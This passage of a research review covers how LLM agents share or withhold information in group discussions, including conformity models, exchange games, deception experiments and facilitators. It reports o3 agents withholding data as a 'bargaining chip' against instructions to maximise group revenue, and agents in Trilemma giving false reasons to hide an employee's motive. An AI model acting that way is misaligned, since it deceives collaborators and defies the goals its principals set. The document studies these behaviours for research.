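- The *withholding rate*, c, is how often an agent publicly gives the majority's answer when its last private answer was different.
- The *internalisation rate*, a, is how often the agent's private answer then matches the majority too.
- The *net correction rate*, γ, is how often agents who face dissent switch from a wrong private answer to the right one, minus how often they switch the other way.

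Suppose only a few agents have the right answer. Their number shrinks when they adopt the majority's view and grows when open dissent corrects others. From one round to the next, it changes by a factor of

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

The right answer spreads if this exceeds one, which requires the withholding rate, c, to be below γ/(γ + a). With a at 0.5 and γ at 0.6, the limit is about 0.55. The number of agents with the right answer then grows by 16 per cent a round when c is 0.4 and shrinks by 17 per cent when c is 0.7. If agents never internalised what they said, withholding could slow the correction but not prevent it, unless nobody spoke up.

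The researchers estimated these rates for nine models. The further a group's withholding rate was above its limit, the less discussion improved on a simple majority vote. This pattern also held on HiddenBench and a set of medical diagnoses, but was unclear for questions that required several steps of research. Agents withheld more when instructed to value agreement and less when instructed to be honest.

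To test whether withholding caused the poor results, the researchers replaced some agents' public answers. Discussion brought almost no improvement when they substituted the majority's answer. When they substituted the agent's private answer, only GPT-4o-mini, an older model, did better. The other three models, including the recent Gemini-3.8-Flash, already gave the same answers in public as in private.

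Secret disagreement was therefore not the main problem for those three models. The withholding rate also counts agents who have changed their minds since the previous round. In most of the rounds counted as withholding, the evidence visible to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, favoured the majority. So the experiment separates private dissent from private agreement, but it does not fully separate conformity from persuasion by one-sided evidence. Even the private answers are only replies to another question, and may not show what a model "believes".

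The evidence was one-sided partly because of what the agents chose to share. Reasoning models mostly disclosed findings that supported their own choice. GPT-4o-mini used evidence less well but more often shared enough of it, and it gained more from discussion. Turning reasoning off, or down to the lowest available setting, increased the benefit of discussion in all six models tested this way.

The advocate on the committee of three disclosed evidence in much the same pattern, but these agents had no stake in either candidate. A record of what an agent disclosed is therefore not enough to show that it withheld the rest to gain an advantage.

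### Withholding with nothing to gain

Some models treat information as rival even when it is not. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), ten copies of a model exchanged 100 pieces of information over 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces. A public list showed who held each piece. Sending a piece cost nothing, the sender kept a copy, and the instructions told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue.

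Agents complete about 204 tasks if they simply ask for what they need, send what others ask for and submit finished tasks. The researchers measured each model against this total. In some runs they also automated the requests, so that agents only had to decide whether to send information, and in others they automated the replies, so that agents only had to ask and submit.

| Model | Normal rules | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
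|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |

OpenAI's o3 did very well when it did not have to decide whether to share, so it understood the rest of the task. Gemini-2.5-Flash, by contrast, shared when asked but was poor at requesting information and submitting tasks.

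Yadav and colleagues conclude that models such as o3 and o3-mini actively withhold information. The evidence is weaker for o3-mini, which sent truthful replies to 95 per cent of requests under the normal rules. Automating the requests cut its output by two thirds, so the change itself may have disrupted the exchange, perhaps by flooding agents with requests.

The evidence is more direct for o3, whose agents deliberately withheld information to gain an advantage that the game did not offer. About 39 per cent of its written private thoughts contained plans to withhold information or bargain with it, compared with none for Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. In one, it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". A bonus for each piece sent, worth a tenth of a completed task, nearly tripled o3's output. Spelling out the simple rule raised its output by 83 per cent.

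### Agents with something to hide

Other experiments give agents a reason to conceal information. In *Trilemma* (2026), four employees in a simulated company let personal AI agents negotiate who will work on what. Two of the agents learn from private messages that their employee wants to avoid a particular colleague, and others then ask them to justify their choices. These two agents cannot be honest, protect the confidence and complete the staffing at once.

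Of 140 agents, 135 acted on the employee's wish. Among these, 107 gave false reasons or presented a true consideration as if it were the real reason, although nobody had told them to lie. In their reasoning, they often acknowledged evidence against a claim but still concluded that the claim was not false. They concealed a motive, which the theory would call a bias, rather than evidence about the right decision. The experiment cannot show whether they did so to get their way or to keep a confidence, since a false reason served both purposes.

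*When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) measures the damage a deceiver can do. It compares 360 discussions among honest agents with 360 in which the researchers assigned one agent to deceive the others. Groups that combine honest evidence well do not necessarily cope with evidence that includes a deceiver's claims. Because the researchers assigned the deception, the comparison does not show how often agents would deceive on their own initiative.

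Agents with opposed aims can also reveal too much. In *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, they gave away the secret word. A bad result in a competitive game may therefore reflect poor strategy as well as a willingness to withhold.

The cleanest way to identify withholding for advantage is to keep the evidence the same and change only the payoffs, as Toma and Butera did with people. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of games for language models, includes a suitable starting point in which one of five players sees the true state and may disclose or withhold it before the group chooses an action. Comparing how often a player withholds when it shares the group's goal and when it does not would show how much of the withholding is strategic.

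### Facilitators for people

Facilitators can encourage people to share more, but this does not always improve decisions. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), 281 groups of five chose a host city for a sporting event. With one point for each favourable fact and minus one for each unfavourable one, the best city scored 6 on all the facts combined and its main rival scored 2. But on any one member's facts, the rival scored 3 and the best city only 1 or 2.

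| Support for the group | Chose the best city | Would have chosen it by adding up the facts mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 60% |
| One message asking people to share | 21% | 48% |
| Human facilitator | 30% | 47% |
| AI facilitator | 23% | 63% |

The AI facilitator, GPT-4o, kept a tally of pros and cons and called on quiet members by name. Groups it helped mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than unaided groups, a moderate to large effect (d = 0.61, or 0.61 standard deviations). But the differences in how often groups chose the best city were not statistically significant. Many groups mentioned enough facts to identify the best city but still chose another. Facts about the rival city were more strongly associated with the final choice than facts about the best one. As in Toma and Butera's competing groups, a lack of sharing was not the only obstacle to choosing correctly.

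Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had more success with 138 groups of three who were choosing a job candidate. Their facilitator, based on GPT-5, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when the group agreed too early. It did not know how the candidates compared. The share of groups that agreed unanimously on the best candidate was 32.6 per cent without the facilitator and 56.5 per cent with it, whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. Each version multiplied the odds of success by 2.69, but with only 46 groups in each condition, the plausible range is 1.15 to 6.28.

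Members could disclose six private facts about the best candidate. On average they disclosed 1.7 without help, 1.9 with private messages and 2.3 with group messages, and only the increase with group messages was statistically significant. Private messages improved results just as much, so better sharing cannot fully explain the improvement. The facilitator also made unanimous votes more common. A group counted as a failure if only two of its three members chose correctly, so some of the improvement may have come from persuading the third member.

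The two experiments differed in ways that could explain their different results. Córdova and colleagues told participants exactly how to identify the best candidate, and members' private information did not all favour the same wrong candidate. In the experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, everyone started with information that favoured the same wrong city.

### Directing discussions between AI agents

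Babu and colleagues' system, Consilience, controls which agent speaks and what it should contribute. At each turn, it can ask an agent to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, provide a new fact or share what it knows after a long silence. The first two requests go to the agent that disagrees most with the group, and the other two go to the agent that has spoken least.

The system scores each possible request by its likely effect on the discussion, including how much uncertainty, disagreement and repetition would remain. A request's *regret* is how far its score falls below the best available. The system sets a limit on regret from earlier discussions, which is the calibration in the paper's title. For example, with 19 earlier discussions and a target of 90 per cent, the limit is the 18th smallest regret. If the new discussion resembles the earlier ones, the proposed request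 is guaranteed to stay within the limit at least 90 per cent of the time, but the final answer is not guaranteed to be correct. If a proposed request exceeds the limit, the system replaces it with the best one.

On HiddenBench, the best version of Consilience averaged 83 per cent across 12 models, compared with 26 per cent for discussion in a fixed order and about 70 per cent for agents who had all the facts but did not talk. The comparison may not be entirely fair, because the methods may not have faced the same tasks. Every score for Consilience is a multiple of 1/45, while the scores for the other methods fit the full set of 65 tasks. Consilience also needs extra computation, because it has to simulate the result of every possible request to calculate regret.

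Picking at random among requests within the limit also worked well, so the gain did not depend on always choosing the best request. Removing the request for quiet agents to share what they know did the most harm, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that agents mainly fail to state their facts.

Training may reduce the need for such a controller. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) gives each agent part of a table of ratings and rewards it for sharing useful entries and requesting missing ones. A program can calculate each message's usefulness from the table, so the reward does not depend on another model's judgement. The trained agents shared more of their private information. But these rewards, like the requests in Consilience, are designed for agents with a common goal. An agent with a rival goal could answer a request with only the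 facts that suit it.
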